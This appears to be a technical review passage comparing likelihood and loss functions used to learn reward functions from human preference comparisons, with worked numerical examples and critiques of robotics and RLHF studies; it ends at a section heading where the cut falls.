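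In their survey, Wirth and colleagues list this work as the example of the sigmoid in a table of losses for linear utilities, although they explain elsewhere that its utility is a deep network. They also call the network's utility convex and infer that the learner can therefore compute a gradient. But a gradient requires differentiability, not convexity, and deep networks generally aren't convex in their weights.

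### Robots that choose their own questions

In robotics, the sigmoid has remained closely tied to linear utilities. When the utility has only a few features, a robot can keep a posterior over their weights and use it to choose questions. Sadigh and colleagues did this for simulated driving in 2017. They described uncertainty about the weights with a log-concave distribution, which can't have several separate peaks. They proved a bound on the number of questions needed, and in simulation their method converged faster than methods that didn't choose or construct their own questions.

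Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, take the sigmoid with m = 1 as their model of the person. To speed up the sampling of weight vectors, they replace it with

min(1, exp(d))

This approximation is close to the sigmoid for large violations. At d = −3, it gives 0.050 and the sigmoid gives 0.047. The two differ much more near zero. At d = −0.2, the approximation gives 0.82 and the sigmoid gives 0.45. For any positive d, the approximation equals 1, so an answer that the weights reproduce leaves their posterior density unchanged, regardless of the margin.

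The approximation's negative logarithm is max(0, −d), the loss whose gradients Sugiyama and colleagues used for their conversational agent. On the cup data, the approximation makes B about 13 times as likely as A, compared with 19 times under the sigmoid. It isn't a true probability model, because the values for an answer and its opposite add to more than 1, and to 2 at a tie. It is still log-concave, so the posterior keeps its single peak if the prior is uniform over a ball.

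Bıyık and Sadigh use a prior that allows only weights θ with a norm of at most 1. They justify the bound by noting that rescaling θ does not change the preferences, but under their sigmoid the bound also limits how consistent the person's choices can be.

Sadigh and colleagues choose each question by calculating how much of the posterior each possible answer would remove. This amount is the average of 1 − p over the current weights, so it is an average of the bounded sigmoid loss. The robot picks the pair of trajectories for which the smaller of the two amounts is largest, so that it learns a good deal whichever answer the person gives.

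Constructing each question this way took between 79 and 189 seconds in Bıyık and Sadigh's five test environments, which is too long for a person to wait. They therefore generated ten questions at a time from 500,000 pairs of trajectories prepared in advance, and removed questions that were too similar. This cut the time to between 4 and 6 seconds per question. In a simple simulated system with noisy answers, the batches needed more questions than the slow method but fewer than random selection.

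They then had ten users answer 150 questions for a driving task and for a task in which a robot tosses a ball at a basket. Both utilities had four features. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving, and about 100 for reasonable convergence on the tossing task. Most users wanted similar driving, but two were more willing to accept collisions, one of whom preferred them to leaving the road. Both tasks needed far fewer answers than the 5,500 per Atari game, mainly because four weights are much easier to learn than a neural network. We can learn little about the loss from these results, because the study compared ways of choosing questions and used the same likelihood throughout.

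The choice between the sigmoid and its approximation, min(1, exp(d)), can still affect which questions the robot asks. A question's score is the smaller of the amounts of the posterior that its two possible answers would remove. If the two trajectories in a question are identical, the sigmoid gives both answers a probability of one half for every θ, so each answer appears to remove half of the posterior. This is the highest possible score, yet the robot would learn nothing from the answer. Under min(1, exp(d)), the same question removes nothing and gets the lowest possible score.

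*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) more broadly criticises robots that choose questions only to reduce their own uncertainty, because those questions may be very hard for people to answer. It proposes choosing questions by information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the weights. For two identical trajectories, all of the uncertainty would remain, so the information gain is zero. The method therefore favours questions that the person can answer confidently but whose answers the robot can't yet predict.

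### Current practice

By 2022, the logistic loss on summed rewards was the usual choice for learning from preferences in both robotics and language models. Knox and colleagues cite about a dozen papers that used it. Their proposal keeps the sigmoid but applies it to regret instead of summed reward, which shows that a designer can change what people are assumed to compare without changing the loss.

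Some recent work combines the loss with pretrained features. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, feed camera images of a robot into DINOv3, a vision network that other researchers had already trained, and a written description of the goal into a language network. They leave both networks unchanged and train only a small additional network that turns the features into a score. Their loss is

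log(1 + exp(−d/τ))

where d is now a difference in score between two single moments. The temperature τ is 1/m, and they set it to 2, which makes m one half. They describe τ as perhaps the most important setting but found training fairly insensitive to the settings they tried. A network can partly compensate for a different τ by rescaling its scores, so this is what one would expect. Unlike Christiano and colleagues, they leave out ties.

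The learned score ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when the true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 after scaling to a common range. Accuracy fell for larger differences, partly because two nearly identical images can have very different rewards, for example just before and just after an object slips from the gripper. The experiment shows that the loss can recover a ranking from images, but it doesn't test the sigmoid as a model of human error because the labels came from existing reward functions, not people.

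The part that Krack and colleagues train is non-linear. A designer could instead sum the same fixed features over the trajectory and apply a single weight vector, which gives a linear utility and a convex fit. However, pretrained features are numerous enough to make overfitting easy. Their version of DINOv3 describes each patch of an image with 384 numbers. If a designer averaged these over the image, 300 comparisons with linearly independent difference vectors would always be separable, even if the person had tossed a coin for every answer, so perfect training accuracy would not be evidence that the weights match the person's preferences. The designer would need to penalise the norm of the weights and test them on held-out comparisons.

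Researchers also still develop methods that keep a whole posterior. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues maintain one over both the reward model and how the environment responds to actions. They start from stored comparisons by a rater of limited competence, then use the posterior to choose what to explore next. Their method outperformed existing ones in simulation and on image generation.

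## The cumulative normal likelihood

The sigmoid assumes that errors in perceiving utilities follow a Gumbel distribution. If the errors are normal instead, the probability of the observed answer is

p = Φ(d / (√2·σp))

Here Φ(z) is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The constant σp is the standard deviation of the person's error in perceiving one trajectory's utility. The loss is −log p, as before.

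Wirth and colleagues call this likelihood "cumulative" in their table of losses. The name can mislead because the sigmoid is also a cumulative distribution function, that of the logistic distribution. Statisticians call the normal version the probit model.

### Thurstone's noisy perception

The model goes back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927). Thurstone wanted to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting. He observed that people judge the same pair differently on different occasions, and concluded that the impression an item makes must fluctuate. The derivation for two trajectories takes four steps.

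1. The person perceives U(τ₁) + ε₁ and U(τ₂) + ε₂, where the errors are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σp.
2. The person picks τ₁ if it seems better, which happens when ε₂ − ε₁ < U(τ₁) − U(τ₂) = d.
3. The variances of independent errors add up, even when we subtract one error from the other. So ε₂ − ε₁ is normal with variance σp² + σp² = 2σp², and its standard deviation is √2·σp.
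4. Dividing by this standard deviation gives a standard normal variable, which falls below d/(√2·σp) with probability Φ(d/(√2·σp)).

The √2 appears because the person misjudges both trajectories. Thurstone used the formula in reverse, to calculate distances from percentages. If an observer prefers one specimen 84% of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, so the specimens lie about 1.41σp apart. This requires many answers about each pair. A preference learner often has only one answer per pair, but it can pool answers across pairs because a linear utility applies the same weights to all of them.

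Equal, independent errors are the simplest of the five cases that Thurstone distinguished, and he recommended it only for rather coarse scaling. In general, the standard deviation of the difference is

√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where r is the correlation between the two errors. An observer in a generous mood may overrate both items, which makes r positive, while a contrast between the items can make it negative. If r is the same for every pair and the errors are equally large, the correlation only changes the scale of the noise. Unequal errors matter more. Suppose the person judges short recordings with an error of 1 and long ones with an error of 3. The standard deviation is then 1.4 for two short recordings and 4.2 for two long ones, so the same d should count for much less in the second case. A single σp ignores this.

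Thurstone defined his psychological scale by spacing the items so that one observer's impressions of each item form a normal distribution, rather than simply assuming normality. He also proposed testing whether a single spacing works for all items. With a linear utility, the features restrict how the trajectories can be spaced, so a preference learner's assumption of normal errors could be wrong.

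### The penalty for a large violation

As with the sigmoid, the answers determine only a ratio, here θ/σp, so a designer can set √2·σp to 1 and let the length of θ adjust. The likelihood is then Φ(d), which differs from a sigmoid with m = 1.7 by at most about 0.01, although the logarithms of the two can differ by a large amount.

| d | Φ(d) | Sigmoid, m = 1.7 | −log Φ(d) | Logistic loss, m = 1.7 |
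|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.968 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.701 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| −0.2 | 0.421 | 0.416 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| −3 | 0.0013 | 0.0061 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| −6 | 0.000000001 | 0.00004 | 20.7 | 10.2 |

For a badly violated comparison, the loss is approximately

−log Φ(d) ≈ d²/2 + log(|d|·√(2π))

For large negative d, the cumulative normal loss grows with the square of d, while the logistic loss grows linearly. Between d = −3 and d = −6, the logistic loss roughly doubles and the normal loss more than triples. The normal loss grows faster because very large errors are much rarer under a normal distribution than under a logistic one.

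On the cup data, the total loss is 8.08 for candidate A and 1.80 for candidate B. A's only violation, the fifth comparison, contributes 6.6 of its total. Under the logistic loss, the same violation contributes 3.0 with m = 1 and 5.1 with m = 1.7. The value at m = 1 exaggerates the difference between the logistic and cumulative normal models, because the logistic sigmoid with m = 1 is also less steep near zero.

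The best weights for the five comparisons are (−0.49, 1.17), with a loss of 1.32. They point within 2 degrees of the best weights under the logistic loss and also reward moving away from the shelf. The steeper penalty makes little difference here because both learners can fit the fifth answer by reversing the weight on progress, which leaves no comparison badly violated.

It matters more when the other answers hold the weights in place. Suppose progress is the only feature, and the person gives twenty answers with a difference of 0.5 and one with a difference of −3. Both losses keep the weight on progress positive, so both fitted models contradict the odd answer. The logistic model gives each of the twenty ordinary answers a probability of 70%, and the normal model gives each only 61%, although the person answered this way in 20 of 21 cases. To make the one large mistake more probable, the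 learner has to treat the person as unreliable in general.

A program should also compute log Φ(d) directly instead of computing Φ(d) first and then taking its logarithm. Below about d = −38, Φ(d) rounds to zero in double precision, so its logarithm becomes negative infinity.

### Convexity and the approximate posterior

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, introduced this likelihood to machine learning as a new one, without citing Thurstone. They started with a person who never errs, added normal noise to both utilities, and arrived at the same formula. They also proved that the loss is convex. With √2·σp = 1, let n(d) be the height of the standard normal bell curve at d, and let

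r(d) = n(d) / Φ(d)

The slope of the loss is −r, and its second derivative is r(r + d), which is positive for every d. In gradient descent, r determines how strongly a comparison moves the weights. It is 3.28 at d = −3 and keeps growing as the violation gets larger, whereas the corresponding factor for the logistic loss never exceeds m.

Convexity makes the posterior easier to approximate. If the prior on the weights is normal, the posterior has exactly one peak, which a standard solver can find. Laplace's method then replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on that peak, using the curvature there to set its width. This takes one optimisation instead of thousands of random samples.

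For the cup data, with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1 on each weight, the posterior peaks at (−0.32, 0.76), with approximate standard deviations of 0.45 and 0.50. The probability that the weight on progress is positive is therefore about 24%.

The normal likelihood has a further advantage when the learner predicts an answer. Averaging Φ over a normal distribution of weights gives another Φ:

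p = Φ(θ̂·x / √(2σp² + v))

Here θ̂ is the peak and v is the posterior variance of the utility difference θ·x. Uncertainty about the weights therefore acts like extra noise in the person's answers. Suppose a new question offers two equally level trajectories, one of which makes 2 units more progress. The peak weights alone give a 26% chance that the person picks the one with more progress. Including the uncertainty raises this to 32%, closer to 50%.

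The sigmoid has no such exact formula, but Laplace's method works for it too, and *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) had already combined the two. A known weakness of Laplace's method is that the real posterior may be lopsided, and its peak may then differ from its mean. *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification* (Kuss and Rasmussen, 2005) found that expectation propagation, which fits the normal distribution by repeatedly refining each observation's contribution, gave better results.

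### A Gaussian process as a linear utility

Chu and Ghahramani modeled utility with a Gaussian process instead of restricting it to a weighted sum of given features. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, here one under which the utilities of any finite set of trajectories are jointly normal. A kernel K(τ, τ′) sets the covariance between the utilities of two trajectories, and so determines how much the learner can infer about one from an answer about the other.

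A linear utility is a special case. If each weight has an independent normal prior with variance 1, the covariance between two utilities is ψ(τ)·ψ(τ′). For the two cup trajectories from the beginning, with features (2.5, 3) and (2, 1), it is 2.5·2 + 3·1 = 8. A designer can replace this inner product with another kernel, such as

K(τ, τ′) = exp(−(κ/2)·‖ψ(τ) − ψ(τ′)‖²)

where κ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. With κ = 1, the two trajectories have a covariance of 0.12. As with the kernels of the ranking SVM, the utility is linear in a larger set of features, here an infinite one. The learner never has to write these features down, because the best estimate is a sum with one term per recorded trajectory:

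U(τ) = Σᵢ βᵢ K(τ, τᵢ)

The loss stays convex, but the non-linear utility of a whole trajectory no longer splits into rewards for single steps. Wirth and colleagues explain that to keep this split, the designer has to apply the non-linear mapping to each step's features and then add up the results.

Chu and Ghahramani compared their Gaussian process method with a support vector machine on five data sets. They derived the preferences from known numerical values, so these tests involved no human judgement. With the kernel above, the Gaussian process made significantly fewer mistakes on three of the five, for example 12.1% against 15.3% on computer performance data. The comparison most relevant to linear utilities used a linear kernel to rank 201 medical documents with 576 features, and there the two methods performed about equally well. The Gaussian process's noise level and κ were chosen by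 maximising the probability of the training answers, while the support vector machine's parameters were chosen by cross-validation, so the results don't isolate the effect of the likelihood.

The Gaussian process also took hardly any longer as the number of comparisons grew, because its computation time depends mainly on the number of distinct items. It grows with the cube of that number, which becomes a problem if every question shows two new trajectories.

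### Comparing trajectories with a target policy

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, brought the likelihood to behaviour learning, but without a linear utility. They assume that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever trajectory looks more like what that policy would have done. For each trajectory in a pair, the learner estimates its average distance from the trajectories that a candidate policy would produce from the same starting state. The probability of the observed answer is

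p = Φ((distance of rejected − distance of preferred) / σr)

The √2 is missing because Wilson and colleagues add a single error to the difference, so σr corresponds to √2·σp. The unknowns are the parameters of the policy itself, between 12 and 100 numbers in their experiments. The distances are not linear in these parameters, so the convexity proof does not apply, and they approximate the posterior by random sampling.

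They also used the likelihood to avoid questions that are too hard to answer. In one strategy, the learner draws two policies from the posterior and looks for a starting state from which their trajectories differ by at least 1.64σr, where Φ reaches 0.95. On four simulated control tasks, including balancing a bicycle, the learner found good policies even with random questions, though on one task it needed more than 500 random questions to match 50 chosen ones. The expert was a program that drew its answers from the same noise model the learner assumed, so the experiments don't test whether people err in this way.

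### Handing over a water bottle

In their table, Wirth and colleagues cite *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee, 2016) for the cumulative likelihood. The paper describes an experiment in which a robot arm learned from real human feedback to hand a 1.5-litre water bottle to a person who might be standing still or moving past. The learner tuned seven controller parameters, such as the arm's stiffness and how readily the fingers let go, and adapted them to the speed of the person's hand.

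After a handover, the person could compare it with another or rate it from 1 to 10. Kupcsik and colleagues combined both kinds of feedback in one objective, with −log Φ for each comparison and a squared error for each rating. The sum is still convex. Unlike comparisons, ratings fix the overall level of the utilities. People mostly gave ratings when a handover was very good or very bad.

The robot performed 40 handovers before its first policy update and 10 before each later one. Over five independent learning trials, the average estimated reward rose from 6.8 to about 8 on the ten-point scale. The learned controller let the bottle turn more easily with the person's hand, and in faster handovers it reduced the forces on the person. The measured forces are useful additional evidence because the reward figures come from the learner's own model. Kupcsik and colleagues acknowledge that they tested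 only one object and few people. They did not compare the likelihood with any other.

Their Gaussian process predicts utility from the controller parameters and the hand speed rather than from features of the resulting trajectory, so the learner can evaluate 500 imagined handovers per update without moving the robot. Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues (2018), in *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, object that this takes too much human feedback, because Gaussian processes with the usual kernels extrapolate poorly. They keep the likelihood but predict utility from a short, hand-designed description of what happened, such as how far a grasped object moved. A second model learns to predict that utility from the controller parameters. This description plays the same role as ψ(τ), so a designer with good trajectory features could also use a linear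 kernel.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley-Terry reward model as canonical, while the normal version is now used mainly with Gaussian processes. In *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026) use the normal version to help a person choose among language models by comparing their responses to the same prompt. Combining it with Laplace's method gives a closed formula, which they use after each comparison to update their estimate of which hidden objectives, such as cost or brevity, matter to that person.

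## The integrated piecewise likelihood

The sigmoid and cumulative normal likelihoods give every answer some chance of being a mistake, even when one trajectory is vastly better than the other. The integrated piecewise likelihood assumes that the person never errs when the utility difference exceeds M, the noise bound.

Riad Akrour's group developed the integrated piecewise likelihood after APRIL, their hinge-loss method from 2012. *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013) reports that trying APRIL on robots showed the group they could not ignore mistakes in the answers. A companion paper by the same three researchers, *Interactive Robot Education* (2013), gives more of the mathematics. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) tested the likelihood on four control tasks.

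### From a band of doubt to a smooth curve

Suppose the person has a tolerance δ. If the two utilities differ by more than δ, the person certainly picks the better trajectory. If they differ by less, the probability of the observed answer rises in a straight line:

p = 0 if d < −δ

p = (δ + d)/(2δ) if −δ ≤ d ≤ δ

p = 1 if d > δ

With δ = 1, the observed answer has a probability of 75% at d = 0.5, 40% at d = −0.2 and zero at d = −3. The same probabilities result if the person misjudges the utility difference by a random error distributed uniformly between −δ and δ, whereas the earlier likelihoods assume Gumbel or normal errors. Akrour and colleagues' poster for the 2014 paper gives the middle case as (1 + d)/2, which is correct only for δ = 1.

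The learner does not know δ, so it averages over all values from 0 to M and treats them as equally likely. Take a satisfied comparison, with d between 0 and M. Tolerances below d give a probability of 1, so they add d to the integral. Tolerances from d to M add

∫ (1/2 + d/(2δ)) dδ = (M − d)/2 + (d/2)·log(M/d)

The sum of the two parts is (M + d)/2 + (d/2)·log(M/d), and dividing by M turns it into an average. For a violated comparison, tolerances below |d| add nothing, but the rest of the calculation is the same. Both cases lead to one formula:

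p = 1/2 + d/(2M)·(1 + log(M/|d|))

Here p is 1/2 at d = 0. A program must clip d to [−M, M] before applying the formula, which doesn't hold outside that range.

In the table of losses in the survey by Wirth and colleagues, the integral lacks both the integration variable and the division by M. With M = 4 and d = 2, the printed integral gives 3.69, which cannot be a probability, while dividing by 4 gives the correct 0.92. For a fixed M, the missing division is harmless because it multiplies the likelihood of every weight vector by the same constant. But it would bias a comparison of how well different values of M fit the answers, because it inflates the likelihood more for larger M.

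### A steep middle and a hard edge

The likelihood depends only on the ratio d/M.

| d/M | Probability of the observed answer |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.528 |
| 0.1 | 0.665 |
| 0.25 | 0.798 |
| 0.5 | 0.923 |
| 1 | 1 |

For negative d, the probability is 1 minus the value in the table. Akrour and colleagues describe the curve as very similar to the cumulative normal, which is fair for most of its range. A cumulative normal that matches it at d = M/2 differs from it by at most about 0.05. However, the two curves behave differently at d = 0 and d = −M.

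The slope of the curve is log(M/|d|)/(2M), which becomes infinite at d = 0 because the tolerance δ can be arbitrarily close to zero. The model therefore always includes some chance that the person can tell two nearly identical trajectories apart, so even a tiny utility difference shifts the probability noticeably. At d = 0.01M, the probability is 0.528, compared with 0.511 for the matching cumulative normal.

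A violation of M or more has a probability of exactly zero, so one such violation rules out a weight vector, as any violation does under the strict 0/1 likelihood. On the cup data, this excludes candidate A when M is 3 or less, because A violates the fifth comparison by 3 (d = −3).

| M | Likelihood of A | Likelihood of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.0039 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.090 |

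With M = 4, each of A's four correct answers has a probability of 0.692 and the fifth has 0.017, so the product of all five is 0.0039. B is 32 times as likely. With M = 10, B is only about four times as likely, and as M grows further, the probability of every answer approaches 0.5. If M is 0.2 or less, every weight vector of length 1 gives at least one of the five answers a probability of zero, so the posterior is undefined. Just above 0.2, only weights very close to B have a nonzero likelihood, because B's largest violation is smaller than that of any other vector of that length.

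At M = 4, the best weights of length 1 are about (−0.34, 0.94), with a likelihood of 0.191. They violate only the fourth comparison and again reward the arm for moving away from the shelf. The hard edge makes this loss even less tolerant of one large mistake than the logistic loss.

The loss is not convex either, because it is concave for violations smaller than about M/6. With M = 4, it is 1.094 at d = −0.4 and 0.693 at d = 0. A convex loss could be at most 0.894 halfway between them, at d = −0.2, but this loss is 0.916 there. Gradient descent would also encounter an infinite slope whenever a comparison changed from violated to satisfied, and would have no direction to follow from a starting point where some answer has probability zero.

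Akrour's group avoids these difficulties by sampling from the posterior instead of minimising the loss. They require θ to have length 1 and treat all directions as equally likely before any answers. In *Interactive Robot Education*, the program draws thousands of random weight vectors and, after each answer, multiplies the importance of each vector by its p. Once a few vectors carry nearly all the importance, it draws a new set concentrated where the posterior is high. With the closed formula, each update takes little computation because the program never has to evaluate the integral numerically.

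### Choosing M

Akrour and colleagues consider M easier to interpret than the standard deviation of a normal error or the temperature of a sigmoid, because M is a utility difference. A designer can think of M as how much better one trajectory must be than another before nobody could confuse the two.

*Interactive Robot Education* gives an example in which each feature is the share of a trajectory spent in one state, so the features add up to 1. Two trajectories differ most when each stays in a single state and those states are different. Their difference vector then contains one 1 and one −1, so its length is √2, and with weights of length 1 the utility difference can't exceed √2. Setting M to √2/2 therefore means that the person never misjudges a utility difference greater than half this maximum.

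This reasoning still requires a guess about the person. If M is too large, the learner gets less from each answer and needs more of them, but too small an M is worse, because one mistaken answer can permanently remove the person's true weights from the posterior. A cautious designer should therefore err on the large side. In the cup example, no difference vector is longer than 3.01, so M = 4 ensures that no answer can rule out any weights of length 1.

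### A new tolerance for every answer

The posterior multiplies one integral per comparison:

Pr(θ | answers) ∝ Pr(θ) Πᵢ (1/M) ∫ p(dᵢ | δᵢ) dδᵢ

Each answer has its own δᵢ, as if the person drew a new tolerance before every question. If they instead had one fixed but unknown tolerance, the learner would multiply the probabilities first and integrate once at the end:

Pr(θ | answers) ∝ Pr(θ) (1/M) ∫ Πᵢ p(dᵢ | δ) dδ

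The order matters on the cup data. With M = 4 and a single fixed δ, the fifth answer is possible under candidate A only if δ is greater than 3. But a person with such a large tolerance would be almost guessing on the other four questions, so each of A's correct answers gets a probability of at most 58%. A's likelihood falls to 0.0018, while B's is 0.133, or 74 times as high. If δ can change from answer to answer, the fifth answer can be a lapse by somebody who is usually more careful. Each of the four correct answers then keeps its probability of 69%, and B's likelihood is only 32 times as high as A's.

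Akrour and colleagues let δ vary because, with a fixed δ, one abnormally large mistake could stop the learner from finding an otherwise consistent utility. They add that people may change their minds during training, or several people may take turns. They accept that the more cautious model could take longer to identify the weights.

If each δᵢ is independent, the learner also can't use a person's past answers to judge how reliable their next one will be. After a hundred answers that fit the weights perfectly, it still assumes the same noise as at the start. *Interactive Robot Education* concludes that its method lets a robot gradually model the expert's competence as well as their preferences, but this likelihood can't do that, because the designer sets its only measure of competence, M, in advance.

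### Choosing the next trajectory

After each answer, the robot has to decide what to show next. Akrour's group still pairs each new trajectory with the best one so far, so the person has to watch only one new recording. To choose it, they use the expected utility of selection. Ignoring noise, this is the utility of whichever trajectory in the pair is better, averaged over the posterior:

E[max(θ·ψ(new), θ·ψ(best so far))]

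Suppose the learner considers candidates A and B equally likely, and the best trajectory so far has features (2, 2), which gives it a utility of 2 under both. A new trajectory with features (2.2, 2.2) would raise this to 2.2 under either candidate. One with features (3, 0.5) has an expected utility of only 1.75, but the person can always keep the old trajectory. They would get 3 if A is right and 2 if B is right, for an average of 2.5. The robot therefore shows the trajectory with features (3, 0.5). It may be worse than the old one, but the person's choice will also reveal which candidate is closer to the truth.

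An ideal criterion would score a pair by the best trajectory the robot could produce after receiving the answer. Scoring a single pair this way would require solving two control problems, one for each possible answer. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that, under very general assumptions, the best question is also the best set of recommendations. The robot can therefore maximise the simpler criterion instead.

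A person who errs may keep the worse trajectory. Akrour and colleagues prove that, under their noise model, such mistakes lower the expected utility of selection by at most about M/19.6. The loss is largest when the utilities differ by about 0.28M, where the person errs 18% of the time. Smaller differences lead to more mistakes but less utility lost per mistake, while mistakes become rare at larger differences. Akrour and colleagues therefore leave noise out when they choose a question and include it when they update the posterior.

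### A real mistake on a small robot

The 2013 papers describe the same experiment with an e-puck, a small robot with a low-resolution camera. It had to drive up to a second, stationary robot whose lights were on. The researchers divided the camera images into 16 states, 15 for combinations of distance and direction and one for "nothing in sight". The trajectory features measured how much time the robot spent in each state, with earlier steps counting slightly more. After every run of 80 time steps, a person activated the robot's front sensors to say the new run was better than the best so far, or the back sensors to say it was worse.

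In all five training sessions, the robot learned to reach its target after five answers. But in one session, the expert preferred a trajectory that spent much less time at the target. Akrour and colleagues trace this mistake to the third answer, which raised the weight of "nothing in sight" above all the others, so the best policy under the new weights was bad. The robot recovered after one more answer.

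Recovery was possible because the mistake made the correct weights less likely without ruling them out. A worse mistake could have excluded them permanently, because M was 1/2 in this experiment, roughly a third of the largest possible utility difference. One recovery on an easy task is weak evidence for the noise model, especially as nobody repeated the session without it. The experts were the researchers themselves, so the session does show that attentive experts make mistakes.

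In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, the person could also activate the side sensors to say that the new run was neither better nor worse, because the researchers had noticed that early runs were often equally useless. The learner records a tie as two comparisons, one in each direction, and multiplies their likelihoods. The product p(1 − p) is highest at d = 0, where it is 1/4, and falls to zero when the utilities differ by M or more. A tie has twice the influence it would have under Christiano and colleagues' rule, which counts it as half a comparison in each direction.

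The same paper reports a weaker result in simulation. In a grid world with 25 cells, only 75% of 41 runs had learned to reach the goal after 60 answers. Akrour and colleagues partly attribute this to their approximation of the posterior, which used too few weight vectors and did not replace those that had become unlikely. They also suspect that the simulated expert contributed, because it preferred whichever trajectory reached the goal first and gave no credit for staying there.

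### Four tasks in 2014

The 2014 experiments used the grid world again and added three other tasks. Wirth and colleagues also used the grid world in 2016. Each interaction is one comparison.

| Task | Runs | Interactions needed | Queries needed by Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 25 states | 21 | about 30 | not tested |
| Nao robot, 13 states | 5 | 10 | not tested |
| Nao robot, 20 states | 5 | 24 | not tested |
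| Cartpole | 48 | 2 | about 15 |
| Bicycle | 21 | 15 | about 20 |

In the grid world, the agent's attempts to move failed half the time, leaving it where it was. Akrour and colleagues consider 30 interactions slow for such a small world and attribute this to the features, which recorded the time spent in each cell but not which cells were adjacent. An answer about one cell therefore gave the learner no information about neighbouring cells.

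Nao, a humanoid robot, had to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand, within a trajectory of ten actions. The shortest route to the target took five actions in the 13-state version but all ten in the 20-state version, where a single wasted action meant failure. This probably explains much of the rise from 10 interactions to 24.

The cartpole task requires balancing a pole on a moving cart. The utility had nine features, each measuring how much time the system spent near one combination of angle and angular velocity. The largest learned weight was on the feature closest to the upright position, as it should be. Two interactions were enough for every value of M tested. This is impressive for the method as a whole, but it suggests the task was too easy to be much of a test of the noise model.

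For the bicycle, the policy was a neural network with 210 weights, which the robot tuned by evolutionary search. The published graph shows only M = 1, which the paper describes as low noise, although M = 1 was the noisiest setting in the grid world. A noise bound only makes sense relative to the utilities of a particular task, so a designer can't carry it over to another.

The number of interactions also leaves out the robot data the learner needs. Before the first cartpole question, the learner used 33,000 recorded transitions to estimate how the system moves. The grid world and the Nao robot each required 1,000. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues object that in many situations it is unrealistic to have enough such data in advance.

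### When the learner distrusts a competent user

In the grid world, the researchers also varied the simulated user's noise separately from the learner's assumption about it. They drew the user's mistakes from the piecewise model with one noise bound, M_E, and gave the learner another, M_A. Each bound was 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and M_A was never smaller than M_E, so the learner either had the correct bound or overestimated the user's noise.

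The user's actual competence affected learning speed most. A user with M_E = 0.25 trained the agent faster than one with M_E = 0.5, even when the agent wrongly assumed M_A = 1 for the first user and assumed the correct value for the second.

But the learner's assumption also changed how often the user made mistakes. With M_E = 0.25, the same simulated user erred more often when M_A was 1 than when it was 0.25. Akrour and colleagues had not expected this. Their explanation is that a learner that overestimates the user's errors gives each answer little weight, so it improves slowly and keeps showing poor trajectories. These have similar, low utilities, so the user makes more mistakes comparing them. A learner with the correct assumption soon shows better trajectories, whose differences are easier to judge.

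This is a reason not to set M far too high, and it applies to any likelihood with a noise setting. However, the experiment included no case with M_A below M_E. That error is more dangerous for this likelihood because it can exclude the true weights. The results therefore do not show how far a designer can safely lower M.

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026), in *PB²*, find that existing methods perform substantially worse when evaluators make mistakes on similar trajectories. Their method maintains a diverse population of behaviours so that it can show people pairs that are easy to tell apart. This reduces the number of mistakes, whereas the piecewise likelihood limits the damage from each one.

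### Comparing the results with Wilson's

On both tasks that the two papers share, Akrour and colleagues needed fewer answers than Wilson and colleagues, who used the cumulative normal likelihood. The methods differ in too many other ways for the reduction to be attributed to the new likelihood.

The most important difference is that Wilson and colleagues fit a policy directly instead of a utility. Akrour and colleagues attribute their advantage on the bicycle task to learning a utility, which left them with a fifth as many unknowns. The bicycle tasks also differed, with five discrete actions in Wilson and colleagues' version and two continuous ones in Akrour and colleagues'.

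The questions also differed. Wilson and colleagues showed clips of 10 steps for the cartpole and 300 for the bicycle, while Akrour and colleagues showed runs of up to 3,000 and 30,000 steps, respectively. A long run shows whether the pole or the bicycle eventually falls, which a short clip may not. The simulated experts also judged by different standards. Akrour and colleagues' cartpole expert had no target policy and, apart from simulated mistakes, preferred the longer run. To measure the effect of the likelihood, an experiment would have to change only the formula for p.

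## Mixing the 0/1 and sigmoid likelihoods, and an experiment across losses

The 0/1 loss limits the damage from a single wrong answer but leaves many weight vectors tied. The sigmoid likelihood breaks the ties, but it lets one large violation dominate the fit. In 2016, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann tried to get the best of both by mixing them. For n comparisons, the probability of each observed answer is

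p = ((n − 1)/n)·I(d > 0) + (1/n)·σ(m·d)

With five comparisons (n = 5), the indicator has a weight of 0.8 and the sigmoid 0.2. The indicator makes reproducing the person's answers the main aim. The sigmoid is meant to choose among weight vectors that reproduce equally many answers, and to favour larger utility differences. As d rises through zero, p jumps from 1/(2n) to 1 − 1/(2n), or from 0.1 to 0.9 in this case.

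The formula is an odd model of a person. It implies that the person errs on each question with probability at most 1/(2n), so the expected number of mistakes is at most one half, whether the person answers ten questions or a thousand. But being asked more questions doesn't make people more accurate on each one. The dependence on n also means that each new answer changes the probabilities of all the earlier ones, so the learner can't update its posterior by multiplying in one new factor.

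### Does satisfying one more comparison always win?

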